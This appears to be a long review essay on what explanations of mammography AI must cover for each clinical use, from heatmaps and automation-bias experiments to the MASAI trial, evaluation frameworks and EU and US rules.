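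Radiologists who saw heatmaps were still biased in 63 of their 360 decisions on altered AI suggestions. The researchers suggest that they misinterpreted the heatmaps, gave too much weight to the AI's apparent confidence or relied on mental shortcuts under time pressure. Some of the 63 may be ordinary disagreements, because a radiologist reading alone will sometimes choose the neighbouring category. The researchers don't claim to have measured how often such bias occurs in practice. Half of their examinations showed cancer, and the AI's error rate was far above that of a deployed product.

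### Classifying a mass that someone has already found

In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2022) gave four radiologists 200 digital mammograms, each cropped to a box around one mass so they did not have to search for it. Radiologists had previously placed every mass in BI-RADS category 4, and biopsies had shown that 101 were benign and 99 malignant.

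The four readers first classified each mass on their own. They then saw an occlusion heatmap, and after that the model's prediction and its certainty (the probability it gave the predicted class). They could change their answer each time.

| Help available | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5% | 74.8% | 75.0% |
| Heatmap | 76.3% | 76.7% | 75.3% |
| Heatmap, prediction and certainty | 79.3% | 76.2% | 77.8% |

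The gain from the heatmap alone was not statistically significant (p = 0.84), and the total gain was barely significant (p = 0.045). The figures in the middle row are inconsistent. With 99 malignant and 101 benign masses, that sensitivity and specificity would give an accuracy of 76.5%. But 55% of the changes readers made because of the heatmap alone were wrong, compared with 37% otherwise. Every change in a two-way choice either corrects an error or creates one, so a rate of 55% implies a small loss of accuracy. The heatmap probably had little effect in either direction.

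This is roughly what one would expect if the readers already knew the location of the mass and needed to know about its margin. The heatmaps were brightest around the edge of the tumour, which is the part that matters most for a biopsy, but they didn't show whether the model treated that edge as sharp or spiculated. The readers found the maps unintuitive at first and became more comfortable with them during the study.

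Three of the four readers valued the heatmap as a check on the model's quality. They said they revised their decisions when the model's certainty was 70% to 80% and the heatmap looked plausible. A plausible heatmap may have made them more willing to accept the model's prediction, right or wrong. Jungmann and colleagues can't test this because no reader saw the prediction and its certainty without the heatmap.

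Even with all the help, the readers classified about 21% of the cancers as benign, so they could not safely have spared anyone a biopsy. The experiment also provides little evidence about completeness, because the prediction and the certainty are outputs of the model, and adding them did not make the explanation cover more of the model's reasons for them.

A model's certainty can give a radiologist useful information about its behaviour that a heatmap leaves out, provided that predictions with 80% certainty are right about 80% of the time. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a mammography system that shows how reliable the AI's interpretation is. Its use was associated with a sensitivity of 93% and a negative predictive value of 94.6%, but neither figure measures how often readers rejected wrong advice.

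### Finding lesions, and overlooking the ones without a mark

The evidence that AI support helps radiologists find cancers is stronger. In *AI-supported approaches for mammography single and double reading*, Brancato, Magni and colleagues (2025) tested radiologists of varying experience on 150 examinations, 30 of them with cancer. Mean sensitivity rose from 69.2% without AI to 84.5% with AI available during reading. Because the radiologists used the whole system, the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from being shown where to look.

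*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* tracked the eyes of 12 screening radiologists from 10 institutions as they read mammograms with and without a commercial AI system. This comparison can show how the system changes the way radiologists search, but it too can't separate the effect of a mark from that of the score beside it.

Asking readers why they changed their minds is one way to tell whether the AI helped them notice a finding or persuaded them to accept its judgement. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents' reasons for changing a BI-RADS category were split fairly evenly between having overlooked a finding that the AI highlighted, trusting the AI more than their own first judgement, and other or unclear reasons. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason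 was trust in the AI. People don't always know why they changed their minds, but these answers suggest that an overall gain in accuracy can combine both effects.

A reader's experience probably affects how much a mark helps. In *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, Morton reports an experiment by Susanne Gaube and colleagues in which doctors in internal and emergency medicine read chest X-rays significantly better after seeing AI annotations. These doctors would be more likely than radiologists to miss the abnormal region. But in another chest X-ray study, maps showing the location of lung nodules did not improve performance.

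Radiologists also respond to the absence of a mark. Adnan Taib, Yan Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham tracked readers' eyes as they read mammograms with AI prompts. When the AI wrongly indicated no cancer, median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*. The readers also fixated less, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. They seem to have searched less thoroughly, rather than examining a lesion and deciding that the AI was right.

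False-positive AI results had a much smaller effect on how long readers looked. *Automation bias in action* (2026), a conference abstract on mammography reading, reports average fixations of 0.54 seconds with false-positive results and 0.56 seconds without AI, a tiny but statistically significant difference.

The Nottingham experiment used one company's software and readers with little experience of AI, and it included few cases in which the AI correctly found nothing (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). Daily users might learn to search unmarked areas more carefully or come to rely on the AI more.

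An unmarked area is also ambiguous in a heatmap. The model may have judged a density there benign or failed to detect it, and a Grad-CAM map can look the same in both cases. To cover a radiologist's search for a second cancer, an explanation would have to distinguish regions the model assessed as benign from regions where it was unreliable, for example because of dense tissue. None of these experiments gave readers that information.

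### When an explanation makes wrong advice more convincing

Radiologists follow wrong advice quite readily. For the 2023 study *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists of varying experience 50 mammograms with BI-RADS suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that wrong suggestions reduced correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

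AI advice can also mislead when it comes without a heatmap. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, residents assessed fictional breast cases with written risk estimates. They chose the right management in 126 of 150 assessments when the estimate was correct and in 101 of 150 when it was wrong.

In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), Kayser, Menzat and colleagues tested whether an explanation adds to this effect. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who were trained in reading chest X-rays but were mostly not specialists. Each read 80 X-rays and judged whether a condition suggested by an AI, such as pneumonia, was present. The suggestion was correct in 70% of cases.

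Each person read 20 X-rays under each of four conditions: no explanation, a Grad-CAM heatmap, a written explanation, or both. The researchers randomised the order of the conditions, and nobody saw the same X-ray twice. This avoids the main weakness of the Milan experiment. Three radiologists also rated how factually correct each explanation was, separately from whether the AI's suggestion was right.

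Accuracy averaged over all cases did not differ significantly between the four conditions, but differences appeared when the researchers separated the AI's correct suggestions from its wrong ones. When the AI was wrong, participants were 7.3 percentage points less accurate with text alone than with text and a heatmap, and 6.2 points less accurate than with a heatmap alone. Text that was relatively correct made them 10.1% more likely to agree with wrong advice than if they had seen no explanation.

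Heatmaps also misled people, whose accuracy fell by 4.9 points when the quality of the heatmap didn't match the quality of the AI's advice. For example, a heatmap may highlight an abnormal part of the lung while the AI names the wrong disease. The equivalent in mammography is a heatmap that correctly marks a mass while the AI suggests the wrong category for it.

The participants preferred the written explanations and ranked heatmaps last. On average, they thought the model with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although both used the same image classifier. This is a reason not to choose explanations by user preference. Radiologists' ratings can also differ from other measures. *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* (2026), a Russian trade-press report, describes an audit of four models for chest X-rays. In typical cases, the models' maps located disease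 no better than templates showing where it usually occurs. In a test with radiologists on 124 cases, a broader map could be more convincing to a doctor than one that strictly matched the target region.

The written explanations covered more than the heatmaps, including the size and severity of a finding and alternative diagnoses. This greater coverage can't fully explain the over-reliance on text, because the combination of text and heatmap covered at least as much as text alone and led to less over-reliance. Format may also matter, since people may trust fluent language whatever it covers. Kayser and colleagues measured whether the content was correct, but not whether it included what the reader needed.

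### The one mammography experiment that varied coverage

Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues came closest to testing completeness in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (2023). They randomly assigned 92 radiologists to seven groups and showed them 15 mammograms with BI-RADS suggestions for each breast. Eight of the 30 suggestions were wrong, six by one category and two by two categories.

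Three of the groups differed in the explanations they could open. One had only the AI's suggestion, another could also open a heatmap, and a third could open both a heatmap and a bar chart of "case attributes". The bars showed how the shape, margin and density of a mass, the patient's age and genetic predisposition, and the uniformity of the image had supposedly pushed the suggestion toward benign or malignant. This information is much of what a heatmap leaves out. The other four groups could open every explanation and differed in what the researchers had told them about AI beforehand.

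Diagnostic errors did not differ significantly among the three groups. Across all seven, the radiologists were right 78% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 28% of the time when it was wrong.

This is weak evidence that coverage makes no difference, because radiologists rarely used the additional information. They opened the heatmap in 83% of the cases where they could, but looked at the attributes for more than two seconds in only 9%. They had to hover over an information field to see the chart, and it closed after ten seconds. Those who opened it more often were more accurate, but this may be because careful readers open more things. Also, if the seven groups were equal in size, each had only about 13 people, too few to detect a modest difference.

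The study also didn't use a model. A senior radiologist drew the heatmaps and chose the attribute values, so the explanations could be plausible, but there was no model reasoning for them to be faithful to. This is acceptable for studying how people react to explanations, but it can't show whether accurately explaining a real model's reasoning would expose that model's errors.

| Experiment | What differed between the conditions | Whether the explanation's coverage varied |
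|---|---|---|
| Pesapane and colleagues (Milan) | AI advice, and whether it came with a heatmap | No |
| Jungmann and colleagues | Heatmap, then the model's prediction and certainty | No, the additions were outputs |
| Brancato and colleagues | Reading with or without AI | No |
| Kayser and colleagues | Heatmap, text or both | Yes, but the format changed too |
| Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues | No explanation, heatmap, or heatmap and attributes | Yes, but readers rarely opened the attributes |

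### An experiment that varies completeness

A proper test would keep the model, the masses and the advice the same and change only how much of the required information the explanation covers. The researchers would have to list that information before they began. For a radiologist choosing between a biopsy and a follow-up mammogram, it might include the location of the mass and the type of margin the model detected.

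Four conditions would be enough for a first experiment:

| Condition | What appears beside the AI's advice |
|---|---|
| Advice only | Nothing |
| Heatmap | The location of the mass |
| Heatmap and margin | The location, and a sentence naming the margin type that the model detected on each part of the border |
| Heatmap and filler | The location, and an equally long sentence that is true but irrelevant to the biopsy, such as the image size and the software version |

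The filler condition is important because extra information can impress people or slow them down regardless of its content. Kayser and colleagues found that participants averaged 36.0 seconds per X-ray without an explanation and 43.1 seconds with text and a heatmap. If the margin sentence helped no more than the filler sentence, its content would not explain the benefit. Both sentences should be on the screen from the start, since readers may not open them otherwise.

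The statement about the margin also has to reflect how the model reached its prediction. IAIA-BL would meet this requirement because it computes its cancer probability from margin scores. Its poor margin classification at other hospitals would be useful, because it would supply real mistakes instead of invented ones. These should include cases where the model misclassifies the margin, for example by calling a spiculated border circumscribed, and cases where it classifies the margin correctly but is wrong about cancer. A radiologist can catch the first kind by comparing the statement with the image. The statement gives her no way to catch the second kind, and because it is correct, it might make her more likely to accept the wrong advice.

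A study could have 60 radiologists, in four groups of 15, each read 80 masses once. The masses would be split into four sets of 20. Each group would read each set under a different condition, and the pairing would change between groups so that every mass is read under every condition. The researchers would also vary the order of the conditions. The masses should include some that radiologists had originally followed up without a biopsy, because the decision to biopsy is open for those patients.

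The main outcome should count correct advice as well as wrong advice:

D = (share of correct advice followed) − (share of wrong advice followed)

These invented results show why following less wrong advice is not enough:

| Result | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap alone | 85% | 40% | 45 points |
| Added detail makes all advice more persuasive | 95% | 50% | 45 points |
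| Added detail makes readers more suspicious | 75% | 30% | 45 points |
| Added detail helps readers recognise errors | 85% | 25% | 60 points |

Readers in the third row follow wrong advice less often than with the heatmap alone, but they are no better at telling wrong advice from correct advice.

The experiment would need about 7.84 × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.75)/0.15² ≈ 149 independent decisions per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 25% at the usual 5% significance level. If 24 of the 80 masses came with wrong advice and 12 of those involved a misread margin, each radiologist would see three of the 12 under each condition, so 60 radiologists would make 180 such decisions per condition. That is barely enough, because decisions by the same person are not independent, and detecting a change in D could take more.

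The same radiologists should also search whole mammograms for small lesions under the same four conditions. Completeness depends on the task, so the margin sentence should help with the biopsy decision but add little to the search. If it improved both equally, it probably made the radiologists look more carefully. If it improved neither, then either the researchers chose the wrong scope or radiologists can already judge the margin well enough without the model's assessment.

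## What an explanation must cover for each clinical use

A breast clinic may use AI for several purposes, and a heatmap that is enough for one can be nearly useless for another. The table compares six uses. Its scopes and tests are proposals, and a clinic could reasonably choose others.

| Use | User's question | Required scope | Harm if part is missing | Test that could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
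| Sorting examinations by score | Can one radiologist read this examination instead of two? | The cancer rate at each score, overall and by breast density, age and machine | Cancers in a group that the model scores badly get fewer readings | Count the cancers among low-scoring examinations in each group |
| Marking lesions for a reader | Where should I look, and where can't I rely on the software? | Every suspicious location in both views, the kinds of finding the software marks, and the areas where it is unreliable | The reader overlooks a cancer that has no mark | Give readers examinations with one marked and one unmarked cancer |
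| Deciding on a biopsy | Does this mass need a biopsy or a follow-up mammogram? | The margin and other features the model used, their effect on the score, and the cancer rate at that score | An unnecessary biopsy or a late diagnosis | Change the margin in the image and see whether the stated margin and the score change |
| Setting screening intervals by risk | When should this woman come back, and why? | The risk over that interval and the kind of evidence behind it | A woman who needs more images now waits for her next screening | If the stated reason is density, remove small regions one at a time and see whether the score stays about the same |
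| Auditing a model for shortcuts | Does the model use something it shouldn't, and for how many patients? | Its behaviour over many examinations, including its response to the background and the overall look of the image | The fault spreads to other hospitals | Build a known shortcut into a model and see whether auditors find it |
| Answering a patient | Why did you call me back, and who decided? | The finding in plain words, the software's part in the decision, the chance of cancer and the next step | Needless fear, false reassurance or no way to object | Ask her to explain the answer in her own words |

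### Sorting examinations and marking lesions

In the Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), software called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*.

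In earlier studies of the same software version, 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10. The other 10% to 13% would get one reader under MASAI's rules instead of the usual two. Whoever runs the service needs to know whether those cancers occur mostly in one group, such as women with dense breasts. Heatmaps of individual examinations can't show this, because it requires comparing rates across thousands of women.

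The rates matter even more if nobody reads the low-scoring examinations. The French Institut national du cancer (2026) summarises a study of such a system, in which radiologists' workload was 63.6% lower and the detection rate rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000, but the recall rate rose by 14.8%. Such a service would learn of a cancer in an unread examination only when it caused symptoms or appeared at a later screening, so the test in the first row of the table takes years.

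A radiologist who uses marks has to know what an unmarked area means. In MASAI, the software displayed marks only on examinations with a score of at least 8, and only over regions that scored above 42 on a scale from 1 to 98. On an examination with a score of 9, an unmarked density could have scored 41 or 1, and the radiologist couldn't tell which.

The reader could learn these rules in training, so a complete explanation doesn't have to put everything on the screen. But she would not learn from them whether the software is unreliable in this patient's dense tissue. The eye-tracking experiment in Nottingham also suggested that readers may search less carefully where there is no mark.

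### Screening intervals, audits and patients

A radiologist who sets a screening interval needs to know the risk over that interval and the kind of evidence behind it, since a model may use different evidence for one year than for five. Suppose a model predicts a five-year risk of 6%, and the explanation gives dense tissue in both breasts as the reason. An engineer can test this by removing small regions of the image one at a time and rerunning the model. If removing one region lowers the predicted risk to 2%, the model relied mainly on that region and the stated reason was wrong. The woman may then need more images now, not just an earlier screening appointment.

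Pesapane and colleagues similarly recommend that researchers studying risk models state whether an explanation represents the tissue as a whole, an asymmetry or a change over time, and choose a test that fits.

An auditor looks for faults that affect many patients, and some of these faults have no specific location in the image. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists by Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli, Bagci and Aktas, gives an example from mammography. Models trained on one manufacturer's images learned characteristics of its equipment and did worse on images from other machines. These characteristics can appear throughout an image, so a heatmap may have no spot to highlight. An engineer would do better to alter a mammogram to look like another manufacturer's image and compare the model's scores for the two versions.

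An evaluator can test an explanation method for auditing by training a model with a deliberate fault. For example, the evaluator could add a small symbol to the corner of 90% of the training images with cancer and 10% of those without. Auditors who don't know about the symbol then study the explanations. If they don't find the symbol, the method isn't good enough for this use. Even if they find it, they still have to run the model with and without the symbol on, say, 1,000 examinations to learn how many scores depend on it.

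A patient who asks why the clinic called her back is asking more about her care than about the model. Pesapane and colleagues report that patients worry about misdiagnosis, privacy and responsibility, and tend to prefer AI that assists clinicians to AI that replaces them. A useful answer would include her chance of having cancer. In MASAI's safety analysis, 244 of the 861 women whom radiologists recalled in the AI group had cancer, or about 28%.

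An explanation can easily leave out how the software influenced the decision. Radiologists in the MASAI trial had instructions to recall women with the highest 1% of scores, except for obvious false positives. The score may have decided the recall for some of these women, but a heatmap of the lesion would not show that.

### A written requirement for the biopsy decision

If a clinic writes the required scope down, it can establish that an explanation has failed to meet it. Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainability*, propose a card that describes an explanation method, its audience and task, its limitations and its validation. They work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. A requirement for the biopsy decision could use similar headings:

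| Heading | Requirement |
|---|---|
| User and decision | A breast radiologist has found a mass and is choosing between BI-RADS category 3 (follow-up after six months) and category 4 (biopsy) |
| Location | The display shows the mass in both views |
| Margin | It names the margin type that the model assigned to each part of the border |
| Effect on the score | It shows how the score would change if the radiologist rejected that margin type |
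| Cancer rate | It gives the number of earlier masses with a similar score and the number that were cancer |
| Omissions | It lists what the model doesn't use, such as earlier mammograms, age and family history |
| Limits | The software gives no score for a mass with an obscured margin |
| Reading time | A radiologist can take in the display within 15 seconds |

Each line needs a test with a pass mark, and the marks below are only illustrations. To test whether the margin line is faithful to the model, engineers could edit 100 images so that a spiculated border becomes smooth. The stated margin would have to change in at least 90 of them, and the score would have to move by about the amount displayed. To test whether the margin line is correct, three radiologists at a hospital that supplied no training images could label the same set of masses, and the model would have to agree with them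 as often as they agree with each other.

Estimating the cancer rate takes the most data. The usual threshold for a biopsy is a 2% chance of cancer. To be 95% confident that the rate among masses below the model's cut-off is lower than that, the clinic would need at least 149 such masses with no cancer among them. If the true rate were 2%, the chance of seeing none in 149 would be 0.98¹⁴⁹ ≈ 0.049. If one of the masses were cancer, the clinic would need 236. IAIA-BL, the model that classifies margins, would fail this test because 6 of the 30 masses below its cut-off were cancer.

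A Grad-CAM heatmap could meet at most the location requirement. A company that offers no other explanation could still sell its software for finding masses, but not for choosing between follow-up and biopsy.

The limit on reading time is there because wider coverage can slow people down. Lago and colleagues cite an experiment by Fuxin and colleagues in which people took 140% longer with structured diagrams than with heatmaps. An interactive version of the diagrams cut response times by 30% and raised accuracy by 30%, so layout matters as well as content.

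Some radiologists would want more on the list, such as the shape of the mass or its change since the last examination. They can argue about a specific item, which they couldn't do if the requirement were that the heatmap should increase trust. Moshkovitz and colleagues give "helps trust" as an example of a vague claim and ask for claims that an experiment could refute.

### Whether a well-validated tool needs an explanation

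Such explanations may seem unnecessary if the software demonstrably works. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they act, because patients in trials did better on them. Pesapane and colleagues come close to this view of AI, although they write about explanation methods. They would accept some opacity if there were preregistered acceptance tests, checks across scanners and populations, and honest monitoring after deployment.

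The best evidence for this objection comes from MASAI, the first randomised trial of AI in mammography screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each examination without AI.

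| Outcome | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists (first 80,020 women) | 46,345 | 83,231 |

An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last round. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore shows that the rate with AI was not more than 20% higher, the limit the researchers set beforehand, but it doesn't show that AI prevents interval cancers. The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031) but did not extend to in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue.

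In the earlier safety analysis, screening found 244 cancers in the AI group and 203 in the control group, with almost the same number of false positives (617 and 614). Radiologists in the AI group did 44.3% less reading.

They achieved this without seeing any reasons for the scores. Each examination's score appeared in the worklist and on the image monitor. The radiologists first read the images without marks and then, if the examination scored 8 or more, with marks over suspicious calcifications and soft-tissue lesions. Each marked region had its own score. The procedure Lång and colleagues describe includes no heatmap, description of lesion margins or explanation of why a region scored highly.

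A score and a location were evidently enough for good screening results in this setting. The objection seems right about sorting examinations, and probably about marking lesions, provided somebody has measured how well the scores perform. MASAI can't show whether reasons would have improved the results, because no group received them. At this stage the radiologists could only clear a woman or recall her, so the results don't extend to the choice between follow-up and biopsy.

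The setting was also favourable, as 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years of experience in breast imaging. The researchers used one type of mammography machine and one AI system, and want confirmation from other countries, according to The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* (2026). Gommers said that the study does not support replacing health professionals with AI. The British study *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) likewise notes that the benefits in prospective studies depend on which AI tool a service uses and how.

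A much larger trial in England, called EDITH, will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that recruitment had begun by December 2026. The trial therefore has no results yet.

### Audits, unfamiliar cases and disagreements

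A trial measures how well software works on the patients and machines it includes. MASAI used one manufacturer's machines, so it could not have shown whether the software depended on the look of their images. A second trial with other machines could reveal a drop in performance without any explanation of the model, but engineers would need to know what the model responds to before they could find the cause and fix it. Even the programme that Pesapane and colleagues favour over full transparency includes checks of "causal alignment", which test whether the model relies on the right evidence.

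Software is also used on images unlike those in its validation data. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports a test of Google's mammography software on 115,973 mammograms from five NHS screening services. The software's sensitivity was 0.541, compared with 0.437 for the first human reader, and its specificity was slightly lower (0.943 against 0.952). The researchers then ran the software at 12 sites without letting it influence care, and had to recalibrate its threshold because the new data differed so much from the old.

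This example is a stronger argument for monitoring than for explanations, because a clinic can notice such a shift by comparing this month's scores with last year's but would probably not notice it from heatmaps.

An unusual patient is harder to detect, because one examination hardly changes the distribution of scores. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* describes two ways to estimate how reliable a single prediction is. Deep ensembles compare the predictions of several separately trained models, and Monte Carlo dropout runs one model repeatedly with different parts switched off. Suppose a woman has an unusual surgical scar and five models give her scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The average is 0.5, but a radiologist should give it much less weight than if all five scores were close to 0.5. The review warns that these estimates can also fail on unfamiliar images.

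Validation doesn't settle what to do when the radiologist and the software disagree. Suppose both read the same 1,000 examinations. The radiologist flags 40 and the software flags 50, with 20 flagged by both. The service recalls 70 women if one flag is enough, or 20 if both must agree. If radiologists meet to resolve the 50 disagreements, the number recalled could be anywhere from 20 to 70.

AI's effect on recalls varies about as widely in real services. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2026), a meta-analysis of more than one million examinations, found that using AI as an independent reader changed the number of recalls by −20% to +90%. The change depended on how often the software's readings differed from the radiologists' and on the rule for resolving those differences. Using AI to sort examinations reduced recalls by 11% on average.

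The information radiologists need to resolve a disagreement depends on the workflow. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) describes the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, in which radiologists read without seeing the AI's results. An examination above a set score went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The people at such a meeting have to reconsider a mammogram that two colleagues have cleared, and they would struggle to do this efficiently without knowing which part of it raised the score. MASAI's radiologists had a similar need when they judged whether a high-scoring finding was an obvious false positive.

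For both of these tasks a mark may be enough, because the radiologist can look at the place and judge it herself. If the software marks the same place she does but assigns a different category, she needs to know how it assessed the margin. So these replies show that some users need an explanation even of a well-validated tool, but not that a heatmap would meet that need.

### How researchers check explanations now

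Lago and colleagues propose four criteria for explanations in medical devices and say developers should test them in a fixed order. They applied the first three to two kinds of heatmap, Eigen-CAM and Ablation-CAM. Ablation-CAM removes parts of the model one at a time and measures how much each contributes to the prediction.

| Criterion | Question | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
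| Consistency | Does the heatmap stay similar when the image changes slightly? | Changed the radiation dose and rotated the image | The heatmaps varied noticeably while the model's accuracy stayed stable |
| Plausibility | Does it match the known answer? | Compared the highlight with the lesion's location | Ablation-CAM did significantly better |
| Fidelity | Does it match what the model computes? | Randomised parts of the model and covered the most highlighted region | Ablation-CAM did better |
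| Usefulness | Does it help the user with the task? | Left this for studies with clinicians | None yet |

The study used 150 synthetic mammograms, half with one lesion, so the exact location of each lesion was known, which gives a cleaner comparison than boxes drawn by radiologists. The lesion detector was trained on fatty breasts with lesions of 7 mm radius and tested on lesions of 5 mm to make the task harder. However, synthetic images with at most one lesion don't show how the heatmaps would perform on several faint findings in a real patient.

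One of their fidelity examples is debatable. When they covered the most highlighted region, the heatmap changed a lot but the model's prediction stayed the same. They take this as a sign of higher fidelity because the heatmap responded to the change in the image. Under the deletion test, however, the unchanged prediction would be evidence against the heatmap's fidelity, since the prediction evidently didn't depend on that region.

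The order of the tests suits radiologists better than auditors. An explanation has to pass the plausibility test before anyone tests its fidelity, and has to pass both before it reaches users. A heatmap that exposed a model's reliance on a hospital's name could fail the plausibility test, even though an auditor needs to see it. Lago and colleagues wrote the framework for clinicians, not developers. An auditor using it should skip the plausibility test.

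The framework has no separate criterion for completeness. The closest is clinical relevance, a part of usefulness, which concerns whether the explanation addresses the critical aspects of the task. For example, an explanation of a breast density assessment should focus on the dense tissue. The framework sets no pass marks for any criterion and leaves developers to define and justify them for each application.

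Few mammography studies would get far through these steps. Pesapane and colleagues sorted their 14 studies by the most rigorous test that each had applied to its explanations:

| Most rigorous test | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Visual plausibility only | 5 |
| Measurements within the study's own data | 7 |
| Assessment on data from elsewhere | 2 |
| Test with readers or in clinical work | 0 |

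The review covers journal articles up to January 2026. It excludes conference papers and preprints, where much machine learning research appears, and reader experiments such as the one in Milan.

A high rank doesn't imply a complete explanation. One of the two studies in the third row tested IAIA-BL at other hospitals, where its margin classification became unreliable. Pesapane and colleagues also scored each study on whether its test of the explanation fitted the clinical task, which comes closer to measuring completeness.

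The pattern extends beyond mammography. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* cites a systematic review of 490 deep learning studies in radiology published between 2016 and early 2021. Of these, 179 included some kind of explanation, and one used a formal measure of its quality.

People who use explanation methods report similar habits in other fields. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, respondents described a recent project and could choose more than one answer to many of the questions:

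| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Compared explanations with expert knowledge | 44.1% |
| Used quantitative measures | 35.3% |
| Did not evaluate faithfulness, or assumed it | 23.5% |
| Ran a user study | 11.8% |
| Did not know how to check an explanation's quality | 44.1% |
| Had difficulty explaining the results to end users | 44.1% |

The survey had only 34 respondents, so 44.1% is 15 people, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 27% to 61%. It was not specific to medicine. Most respondents (76.5%) found the explanations moderately or significantly helpful, but Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that people who had found explanations useful may have been more likely to take part, and that earlier research found enthusiasm among people who misunderstood the explanations.

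Comparing an explanation with what experts know tests only whether it is plausible. A respondent who had written down what the explanation must cover would at least know what else to check.

### What EU and US rules ask for

Neither the European Union nor the United States requires a particular kind of explanation for software that reads mammograms, judging by the rules described in *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, classifies many medical devices that use AI as high-risk. Providers of these high-risk devices must make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and must supply instructions that cover performance, limitations, human oversight and logging.

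Like completeness, this duty depends on what the user has to do with the output, but it doesn't list what an explanation must cover. A score with marks and good instructions, as in MASAI, might well satisfy it for screening. For biopsy advice, a hospital could argue that it can't interpret a score appropriately without knowing how the model classified the margin, though the Act doesn't settle that argument.

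Patients have no general right to an explanation of how the software assessed their mammogram. The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain individual decisions, but not those involving medical devices. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, requires transparency about some automated decisions, but the review cautions against reading it as a universal right to a technical explanation.

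The high-risk duties for AI in medical devices and other regulated products don't apply until 2 August 2028, because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them.

US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, but not software that analyses medical images, so a company can't avoid FDA oversight of its mammography software by adding an explanation. In June 2024 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published non-binding principles on transparency for devices that use machine learning. The regulators encourage manufacturers to describe the intended use, performance, limitations and data, and where appropriate how the model works. According to the review, the principles will probably shape what companies submit to regulators.

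Compliance does not seem to be a major reason for producing explanations at present. Only three respondents (8.8%) to the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues gave it as a goal. Regulators could ask for more without prescribing a method. The description of intended use already identifies a task, so they could ask the manufacturer to list beside it what the user must learn from the explanation and how the company tested whether users learn it.
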